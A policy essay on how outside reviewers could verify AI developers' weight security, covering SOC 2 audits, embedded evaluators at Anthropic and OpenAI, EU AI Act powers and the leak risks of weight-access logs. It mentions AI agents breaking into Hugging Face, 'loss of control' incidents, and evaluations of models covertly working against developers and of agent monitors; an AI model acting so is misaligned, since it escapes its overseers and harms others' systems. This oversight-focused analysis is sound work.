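The AICPA evidently doubts that this has been enough. It has warned that some firms rely too heavily on vendors' software, and that their SOC 2 engagements can end up with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's May 2026 guidance, under which a peer reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five. Engagements that the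 firm has not tailored to each client fail to meet professional standards. Someone who receives only one developer's report cannot make this comparison.

### When assurance on paper fails

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had sound paperwork but poor security when it was breached in 2017. Gomez and colleagues recount that investigators found the company had risk registers and incident-handling policies but had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. Gomez and colleagues use the case to warn against auditing a company's governance without testing its systems. An accountant who relied on documents and interviews could also miss such failures, although the Equifax case did not involve an accountant signing a false opinion. The Journal of Accountancy warns that accountants who rush SOC examinations may take the client's word when they should test.

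In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client of the compliance-software start-up Delve, accused it of faking the attestation process. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleged that the company had produced false evidence and written auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped them. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the founders denied the allegations, blamed a "coordinated smear campaign" and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots.

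Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reports that the chief executive apologised because Delve had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. He promised customers free repeat audits and a new network of auditors. Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, parted ways with it. The AICPA has said it is looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of SOC services, which it did not name. None of this shows that the reports were false.

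If the allegations were true, Delve's customers would have had little more than a signed statement with an accountant's name on it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed certification may also be legally liable for it.

Defenders of attestations can fairly say that nobody has to use a cheap auditor. The Journal of Accountancy advises companies to check an accounting firm's size, qualifications and peer-review results, and to ask how it samples and stays independent. A reviewer of weight security could insist on approving the developer's choice of firm using the same criteria. This would guard against an incompetent firm, but even a competent firm's sample could happen to miss a problem.

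### Internal audit

A company's internal auditors do not have to rely on small samples. They report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check, and are meant to have unrestricted access to company information. Inside the developer's secured systems, they could run every search that a reviewer with direct query access would run and follow up the svc-backup result the same afternoon.

Gomez and colleagues list weight security and access controls among the subjects such a department could examine. They think ordinary IT audit methods transfer well to this work, which needs fewer AI specialists than testing the models. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI developers do so more often after a serious incident and consider continuous auditing, in which software checks records as they arrive.

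Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may distrust internal auditors because they work for the company they are checking. Gomez and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods so that auditors don't examine controls they recently helped to design. To make the work more credible, they favour having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive records can then stay with the executive, while the specialists work from validated answers.

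An outside reviewer would still have to trust that executive, whom the developer pays. That trust is easier to justify if the reviewer writes some of the questions and an outside accountant repeats a few of the searches on the original log. An internal auditor with the invented log could find eng-212's 18 unapproved reads in minutes, but the reviewer might never hear of them unless the developer had agreed in advance to disclose its auditors' findings.

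## Supervised access with redaction, as companies and laws now provide it

Supervised access avoids that problem by bringing the outside reviewer to the original records. The developer still controls what information leaves, usually by redacting (blacking out) parts of what the reviewer wants to publish. So far, AI developers have used this arrangement mainly to let outsiders study how their models behave. A reviewer of weight security could work under many of the same rules, although no developer seems to have offered its weight-access log on these terms.

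### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The current arrangements developed from document reviews. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report arguing that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the team received, including the unredacted text, the version meant for the public, an internal critique and some sample test data.

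METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm in writing, and then tried to test the answers. Anthropic had first indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's account and the checklist.

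The correction is a good reason to ask follow-up questions, since a company can give a wrong answer by mistake. But Anthropic had to find the error in its own records, and METR could not directly verify other answers, such as the company's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the company's redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its public reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted text was relevant to any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified.

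In March 2026, METR applied the same four tests to Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property, although one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", a label that METR thought should also mention operational security. METR believed that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside, and concluded that the redacted information had not much influenced its own views.

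This kind of verdict is useful to a reader who will never see the passages. A reviewer of the invented log could similarly publish the finding that one account made 18 of the 20 unapproved reads, and let the developer remove the account's name and the address 10.8.41.7. Those redactions would leave the finding intact, but if the developer also removed the number 18, the reviewer could say that the finding was no longer intact.

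Anthropic checked both reviews before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, and in March it could also have vetoed publication. It changed nothing in the first review, and METR reworded one minor point in the second. METR said it wanted future checks to cover only redactions. Even an unused veto affects the evidence, because the public sees only the reviews that a developer allowed to be published.

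OpenAI set similar conditions. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that outsiders could freely publish tests of its released models but needed its approval to publish results from testing before release. METR (2026) noted in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

METR has also started to publish short statements about what its reports leave out. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a one-sentence statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information from the companies was important to METR's conclusions. Readers could not learn this from blacked-out text alone.

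### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at the other at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval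 over the full text of reports.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a clause, a developer could reasonably treat every line of a weight-access log as confidential, and the reviewer could then publish only an overall opinion.

OpenAI had already tried restrictive terms that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort on site, using OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report,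 and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The two organisations could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more openness in future.

These physical controls suit a weight-access log because if the reviewer's laptop stays in the building, nobody can steal the log from the reviewer's own office. In August, METR disclosed two of its own security incidents from earlier in the year, so developers have some reason to insist on this. The escort is less suitable, because an employee who watches the reviewer search for svc-backup learns what the reviewer suspects.

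On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

Anthropic announced its own terms the next day, and they matched much of that proposal. Reuters reported that six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six can therefore follow a lead through internal systems themselves, which METR's earlier reviewers could not do from a set of documents.

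Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when an important question depends on it. METR's team also works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

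Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the hidden content. Fixing the categories beforehand makes it harder for a company to read an embarrassing finding and then claim that it is confidential.

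Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is alone in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic grants, and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute. New partners start with less access and less freedom to publish while Anthropic checks that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

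A developer could reasonably apply the same caution to its access log, which it would be unlikely to show to a new reviewer. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so an evaluator who wants to be promoted has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

Reviewers' financial ties to developers are a related concern. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for the first phase of another evaluation. It thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. METR's *Featured Research* page says METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still doubt METR's independence because of ties between Anthropic and the AI safety movement from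 which METR came.

### OpenAI's terms of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

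Each organisation has a specific task:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
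- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

Apollo has published the most detailed rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Under Apollo's publication terms, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

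Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose a reviewer of the invented log worked under the same rule, and an engineer mentioned that several colleagues knew the password for eng-212. The reviewer would first ask the developer to confirm this. If the developer refused, the reviewer could look for proof in the log, such as two laptops using the account in different cities at the same hour, and publish the finding if it found any. Without access to the log, it would probably have to write that the developer had declined to confirm an employee's statement.

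The rule has a fair purpose, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong and a published rumour could do real damage. It is much easier to accept when the reviewer can search the records for proof. A reviewer who can neither search the records nor publish what staff say has to rely on the developer's confirmation, which is close to relying on a signed statement.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on the approved list. This rule would presumably discourage an engineer from reporting a shared password. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded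 evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". Critics compared the terms with that promise, and the terms fall short of it. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, including any on weight security.

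### The terms compared

| Arrangement | Who selects the records | What is excluded | Who can block publication | Are the limits disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's report, March 2026 | Anthropic, partly in answer to METR's questions | Whatever Anthropic did not send | Anthropic, through a general veto | Yes; METR could indicate redactions |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | The researchers, within the code, documents and staff made available | Staff outside the agreed group | OpenAI could redact the public summary | Not independently |
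| Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic grants access for a narrow investigation | Whatever Anthropic does not grant | Anthropic | No such right reported |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | METR, through near-employee access | Customer data, privileged material and, usually, architecture | Nobody; Anthropic can redact set categories | Yes; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | Material withheld for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Nobody outright; OpenAI can request redactions or decline to confirm staff statements | Yes; Apollo can report refusals and explain the effect of redactions |

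The reported terms of these arrangements don't mention weight-access logs or any other security logs. The "monitoring systems" that OpenAI offers its assessors record how models behave during training and use, and don't necessarily show which employees read the weights. Apollo's terms would also let OpenAI withhold weight-access logs on security grounds.

Anthropic's third tier comes closest to providing access to the log. Its excluded categories don't include the log, so METR might be able to ask for it. But METR has the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and a well-run company might not let those teams see the log.

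METR's published work has touched on weight security only in passing. In the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed it protected its weights from some forms of insider risk. METR mostly agreed, but thought an AI model might find more ways to gain extra privileges than a single employee could. The evidence METR listed for that review included Anthropic's internal critique and its answers to questions, but no access records. No later review in METR's *Updates* (2026), which run to 5 November, has weight security in its title.

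Developers could extend the arrangement to logs with few changes. The reviewer would search the original log on a company laptop that could not leave the room. Both sides would agree in advance that the developer may redact names, addresses and system identifiers, but not counts, dates or the existence of an exception. The reviewer's report would end with a redaction statement.

In spring 2026, Anthropic also tried a more restrictive method with a different kind of sensitive record, letting three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude. The institutions worked through a privacy-preserving tool that Anthropic's staff use to find patterns across millions of conversations, and Anthropic additionally audited the data it shared with them for privacy. A similar tool for access logs could let a reviewer count unapproved human reads by account without learning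 anyone's name. It would be less useful for the svc-backup lead, which depends on seeing individual records and the address they share.

### What the law lets a regulator demand

All these arrangements are voluntary. Leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters noted that the one-page text does not say how the reviews should work.

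The European Union's AI Act has more force, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. That could include who has read the weights, and perhaps the access records themselves, if the Commission can show it needs them to judge the provider's security.

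Providers usually answer a request for information with a prepared account. The Act makes this account more reliable than a voluntary summary because the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Article 92 goes further by letting the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help. It can also request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, but the article does not mention logs. A provider could argue that who has read the weights is a separate matter from the model. The Commission would reply that it cannot evaluate the model's cybersecurity without knowing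 who has reached it, and a court might have to decide.

Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use these powers. A business customer or a non-profit such as METR cannot use them independently. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the public might learn less from a compulsory inquiry than from METR's voluntary reviews.

Lawsuits are another way to get the records. According to ITPro, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. In American civil cases, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and a judge can supervise access by ordering that only lawyers and named experts see the sensitive ones. But this normally happens after something has gone wrong, and it covers only records relevant to the case.

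### Access that depends on consent

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave, whereas a developer that lets reviewers in voluntarily can.

The threat can have an effect even if no one states it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work, and thezvi argued that this could discourage other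 employees from talking to assessors.

Defenders of voluntary access can answer that reviewers now disclose many of the limits on their work, which lets readers discount the findings. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a reader thinks one developer in ten has a serious problem with access to its weights. Developers with a problem refuse to confirm an important fact 80% of the time, and developers without one refuse 20% of the time, out of ordinary caution. After reading that a developer refused, the reader should put the chance of a serious problem at about 31%. If the developer did not refuse, and the reader knows this because the reviewer reports every refusal, the chance falls to under 3%.

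The calculation depends heavily on how often innocent developers refuse. If they refuse 60% of the time, a refusal raises the reader's estimate only from 10% to about 13%. Companies that treat nearly everything about their security as confidential may well refuse this often, and nobody has enough experience with embedded evaluation to know the rate. The reader also needs to know that the reviewer would have reported a refusal. Apollo may report one but does not appear to be obliged to, and the researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring could not disclose redactions independently.

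So disclosure helps when the reviewer knows about a limit and is free to describe it. It helps much less when a reviewer softens the wording to stay on good terms with the developer, and not at all when the developer never allows a review.

The record so far is mixed. Anthropic had a general veto in March but no veto over METR's findings in October, a change no law required, while OpenAI offered less in November than Altman had promised in September. Reviewers would be in a stronger position if their contracts ran for a fixed period and let them announce it if the contracts ended early. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are fixed periods, but a reviewer of weight security would need longer to compare one year's log with the next.

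## What a leaked log would tell an attacker, and how likely a leak is

A reviewer can compare one year's log with the next only by keeping the first log or trusting the developer to keep it. Developers object to outside copies because a weight-access log describes the routes to the weights. This objection is stronger the more a thief could learn from the log and the more likely a reviewer is to lose it.

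### What each field gives away

A thief would use a leaked weight-access log to plan the theft, since the log doesn't contain the weights and shouldn't contain passwords. MITRE ATT&CK's *Log Enumeration* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, explains that intruders search logs for user accounts, security software and other machines on the network. Some also watch logs in real time to see how the defenders are responding, but a thief with an old copy could not do this.

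The fields of the invented record from the first section would be useful in different ways and for different lengths of time.

| Field | What a thief could learn | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which people and automated services can read the weights | Years, for staff who stay |
| Time | Working hours, night shifts and quiet periods | Years, if habits don't change |
| Object | Names of storage locations and unreleased models | Until the developer moves or renames them |
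| Source address | Which parts of the network connect to the weights | Often years |
| Device | Types of equipment, and perhaps the security products on it | Until the developer replaces them |
| Result | Which attempts the controls block | Until the developer changes the controls |
| Approved request | Whether a read can succeed without approval | Until the developer enforces approval |

Capable attackers look for this kind of information. According to a joint government advisory (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2024), the Chinese state-sponsored hacking group Volt Typhoon studied its targets' network layouts, security measures, typical user behaviour and key IT staff before breaking into American infrastructure. In some cases, the group may have avoided using stolen accounts outside normal working hours so that it wouldn't trigger alerts. A leaked weight-access log would give an attacker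 much of this information in one file.

Ordinary software logs can also reveal a lot about a system. In *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs*, Aghili, Li and Khomh (2024) examined 25 public collections of logs and found network addresses in 80% of them, file paths in 72%, and system configuration details in 36%. They could tell from one machine's name that it ran on Amazon's cloud, probably in Beijing.

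They also surveyed 45 professionals who work with logs. About 86% considered network addresses sensitive, but only 20% said the same of usernames and 18% of dates and times. These answers make some sense for privacy, the survey's subject, but they would be a poor guide to protecting model weights. Volt Typhoon took an interest in key staff and working hours, which usernames and timestamps can reveal.

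A thief could also notice that a storage location never appears in a quarter's records, which may mean the developer isn't recording reads there. In the invented log, all 18 of eng-212's attempts to read the weights without approval succeeded, so evidently no technical barrier enforces the approval rule. A prepared summary that reported 20 unapproved reads would reveal this too, so withholding the raw log isn't enough to hide such a weakness from an attacker. The developer needs to fix it before anyone publishes it.

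A leaked log could help a thief for years if it listed the engineers who understand the developer's systems or showed how its network is laid out, because the developer cannot easily replace those people or redesign the network. Other details lose their value sooner, since the developer can change a password in minutes and rename a storage location in days. CISA (2024) reported signs that Volt Typhoon had kept its footholds in some victims' systems for at least five years, so a similar attacker may well be patient enough to use an old log.

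### The log in RUSI's access–risk matrix

In a report published by the British defence institute RUSI, Hurel and colleagues offer a way to grade the harm. Their matrix rates seven types of access to a developer's models and systems against risks such as model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly.

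The rows closest to a security log are those for configuration and computing infrastructure:

| Type of access | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access that outlasts its permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A weight-access log probably belongs between the two. It describes parts of the infrastructure but doesn't let anyone operate them, so the high ratings seem too severe for a paper copy. A medium rating seems fair for model theft, since the log would help a thief, but the thief would still have to break in. Letting a reviewer search the log through a live account on the developer's network is closer to the infrastructure row, because someone could steal the account.

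Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and expect them to change with context. They based the ratings partly on reported incidents, many of which did not involve outside evaluators. They also warn that attackers can use even low-rated access for reconnaissance.

### METR's two incidents in 2026

METR, which has the closest access to Anthropic of any outside evaluator, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. It sorts its data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information such as model architectures and companies' internal incidents (METR, 2026). It keeps the two most sensitive categories behind internal barriers. A weight-access log would presumably belong in the most sensitive category.

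In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet behind a Google login. A flaw in the largely AI-written app silently turned the login off for several days. An attacker got in and took a key that METR used to run a developer's public models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in free credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often produce heavy use and strange errors, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

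In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers scanned its public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a read-only query tool through its public website for AI agent transcripts. The tool searched public data by default, but a bug could have let someone reach a database of unpublished evaluation data. That database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had included some sensitive model data by mistake.

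An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR took the tool offline and paid the researcher a reward. The hackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug or reached any non-public data. METR considered it highly unlikely that they had found the bug, exploited it, and then located and downloaded the sensitive transcripts without causing a single error message. METR had switched the tool off soon after the tip and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, but the hackers did not try it again.

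The May incident is the closest precedent for direct query access. A read-only tool still lets its users copy any data it can reach. Sensitive data had been put in the database by mistake, against METR's rule, and a bug broke the default limit on searches, so anyone who found the bug could access that data. A developer that built a search tool for reviewers could make the same two errors.

Neither incident involved an access log, and METR believes nobody took sensitive data in either. In March the internal barriers seem to have worked, since the researcher whose server was compromised had nothing more valuable than the key. METR itself reached these findings, with its security consultants. Several AI companies saw the post before publication and prompted minor wording changes. METR held a SOC 2 Type I certification, which could not have ruled out either mistake.

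### Okta's support files in 2023

Okta sells software that manages employees' logins. To reproduce a customer's problem, its support staff may ask for a recording of the customer's browser activity. Okta (2023) warned that these recordings can contain session tokens, data that keep a user logged in. Someone who steals a valid token can impersonate the user without knowing the password.

From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files in Okta's support system. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, counted 134 affected customers, fewer than 1% of Okta's customers. The intruder used stolen tokens to take over login sessions at five of them. The intruder got in through an automated account whose password an employee had saved to a personal Google profile on a work laptop. Okta thought the intruder had most likely compromised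 that profile or one of the employee's personal devices.

This is the clearest of the three cases, because data that customers had given an outside company for an ordinary purpose led directly to attacks on those customers. Unlike that data, a weight-access log shouldn't contain live session tokens. If a developer recorded them by accident, it would have to remove them before showing the log to anyone. The customers' tokens also became useless as soon as Okta cancelled them.

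The intruder also took information that stays useful for longer. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* reports that the intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, except users in separate systems for certain government customers. Many of them were administrators of their companies' login systems. Okta had no direct evidence that anyone was exploiting the list, but warned that these people faced a higher risk of deceptive messages. The identity field of a weight-access log would give an attacker a similar but shorter and more valuable list.

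Giving outsiders data creates a risk, but Okta's trouble with its own logs shows that outsiders with a useful clue can improve a search of the log. For 14 days, Okta's investigators missed the intruder's downloads because they searched for files opened through support cases, while the intruder had used a different tab that produced a different type of record. They found the downloads only after BeyondTrust, a customer, supplied a suspicious network address. A log query had also missed the intruder's final hours of activity, which appeared when Okta reran the query. Staff discovered the full list of users in November, when they noticed that one downloaded file was larger than their reconstruction of it. A forensic firm hired by Okta later found no further malicious activity.

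### The chemical-security tool in 2024

CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, ran an online tool that chemical plants used to submit their security plans. An intruder broke into a remote-access device connected to the tool in January 2024. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a hidden program for running commands and used it several times over two days.

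The tool held analyses of the plants' vulnerabilities, the location of security features, the types of alarms and locks, and personal details of people the government had vetted for links to terrorism. CISA found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the device or took any data. CISA had encrypted all the information and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. It still notified the plants because it could not rule out unauthorised access. Its letter to them is dated 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion (CISA, 2024).

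Security plans are more like an access log than Okta's browser recordings are, since plans and logs both describe how an organisation protects something dangerous or valuable. The case shows that a public body with technical expertise can suffer an intrusion, and that storing many organisations' plans in one place puts them all at risk together. But no leak is known to have occurred, and the case suggests that encryption with well-separated keys can protect records even after an intruder reaches a connected device.

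CISA offered identity protection to people whose details were submitted by plants as far back as December 2015. Far fewer people would have needed that protection if the tool had held only the most recent year's submissions.

### An invented estimate of the risk

These cases show that outside holders get attacked, but we can't estimate a rate from three publicly known cases. The following hypothetical figures show how the risk adds up.

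Suppose a developer and three reviewers each hold a full copy of the log, and each has a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes their copy. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all four avoid one for a year is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so the chance of at least one is about 8%. Over three years, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If only the developer holds a copy, the chance is 2% in one year and about 6% over three.

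| Assumption | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer holds the log | 2% | 6% |
| The developer and three reviewers hold it, with independent risks | 8% | 22% |
| The same four, with half of each holder's risk coming from one shared supplier | 5% | 14% |
| The same four, but each reviewer's yearly risk is 5% | 16% | 41% |
| The same four, but each reviewer deletes its yearly copy after 90 days | 3% | 10% |

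The result depends heavily on how secure the reviewers are. A small non-profit might be easier to break into than a large developer, so 5% could be more realistic than 2%. The estimate also assumes that every breach reaches the log. Neither of METR's incidents reached its most sensitive data. If only one breach in four reached the log, the 22% would fall to about 6%.

It is also doubtful that breaches at different holders are independent. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that the testing firm Irregular attributed incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to the same fault in its test environment. One fault at an outside firm affected three developers, although this was not a log leak. When holders share a supplier, the chance of at least one breach falls, as the table shows, but a single breach is more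 likely to expose several copies. A reviewer that held logs from several developers could leak them all in one breach.

A thief with a leaked log would still have to steal the weights. Suppose a determined thief has a 5% chance of doing so over three years without the log and a 10% chance with it. The three extra copies raise the chance of a leak by about 16 percentage points, so they raise the chance of theft by about 0.8 points, assuming the leaked log always reaches such a thief. The review would make the weights safer overall if fixing the problems it found lowered the chance of theft by more than that, which might well happen if it found that someone else has eng-212's password.

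Keeping every copy on the developer's premises avoids most of the 0.8 points of risk while still allowing the review. Some risk remains because the reviewer leaves with notes and knowledge. Remote searching also avoids outside copies, but it creates a new way into the log, as METR's query tool shows.

### What the safeguards cost

Each protective measure reduces a particular risk and makes some findings harder to reach.

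| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Evidence it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent codes for names and addresses | A thief gets a list of people and machines to target | Links that only the real names show; matches with rotas and tickets |
| Coarser times | A thief learns shift patterns or matches reads to people | The order of events; matches with other records |
| On-site viewing | A thief steals a copy from the reviewer | Work with the reviewer's own tools; later rechecking |
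| Logged reviewer queries | A reviewer misuses access, or nobody knows what a breach exposed | Some independence, if the developer can see the queries |
| Short retention | A thief finds an old copy | Comparisons from year to year |
| Split teams | One compromised account exposes everything | Findings that depend on combining fields |

If the developer replaced "14 May, 02:17:09" with "14 May", the reviewer could no longer see that all 18 of eng-212's unapproved reads happened at night. Six-hour blocks would preserve that pattern but would be too coarse to show whether a read came before or after a repair ticket opened. Aghili and colleagues note that times are often essential for finding unusual activity, and recommend that researchers focus on hiding other sensitive fields. The developer could instead shift all the times by the same secret amount. This keeps the order of events and the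 gaps between them, but prevents the reviewer from matching them with outside records unless the developer shifts those too.

Logging the reviewer's searches takes little effort and helps after a breach. METR extended its logging of database queries after its two incidents. A third party could hold the record so that the developer can't follow the searches during the review, and release it when the review ends, or earlier if someone suspects a breach.

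Deleting the reviewer's copy of a log early is a good choice when the developer keeps the original for several years. The reviewer can return to the developer's log when it needs a comparison, but it would have to be sure that nobody had altered the original in the meantime.

Splitting the log between reviewers is harder to recommend for this work, because if one sees accounts and another sees addresses, neither can discover that svc-backup used the same address as eng-212. It would be better to limit access to the team members who need the log for their review, as METR does with its sensitive data. This limit matters more where reviewers get "employee-equivalent access", which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for, because a thief could use such an account to reach much more than the log.

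Hurel and colleagues recommend several of these measures, including logged sessions, credentials that expire automatically, and environments that users cannot export data from. They also propose assessing an evaluator's own security before granting access. That assessment would address the weakest assumption in the estimate, the reviewer's yearly chance of a breach.

### Coded names and what they hide

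A pseudonymised log replaces each name with a consistent code. If eng-212 becomes P17 throughout, the reviewer can still count 18 unapproved reads by P17 and 2 by other accounts, but someone who stole the log would not immediately know whom to target.

Replacing names with codes protects staff less when the thief knows something about them from another source. Suppose 80 people have access, and the thief knows three unrelated facts about one engineer, such as a week of leave, a usual working pattern and a starting date. If each fact fits one account in four, the candidates fall from 80 to 20, then to 5, and then to about 1. The thief can then match the engineer's name to a code and read the engineer's whole history in the log.

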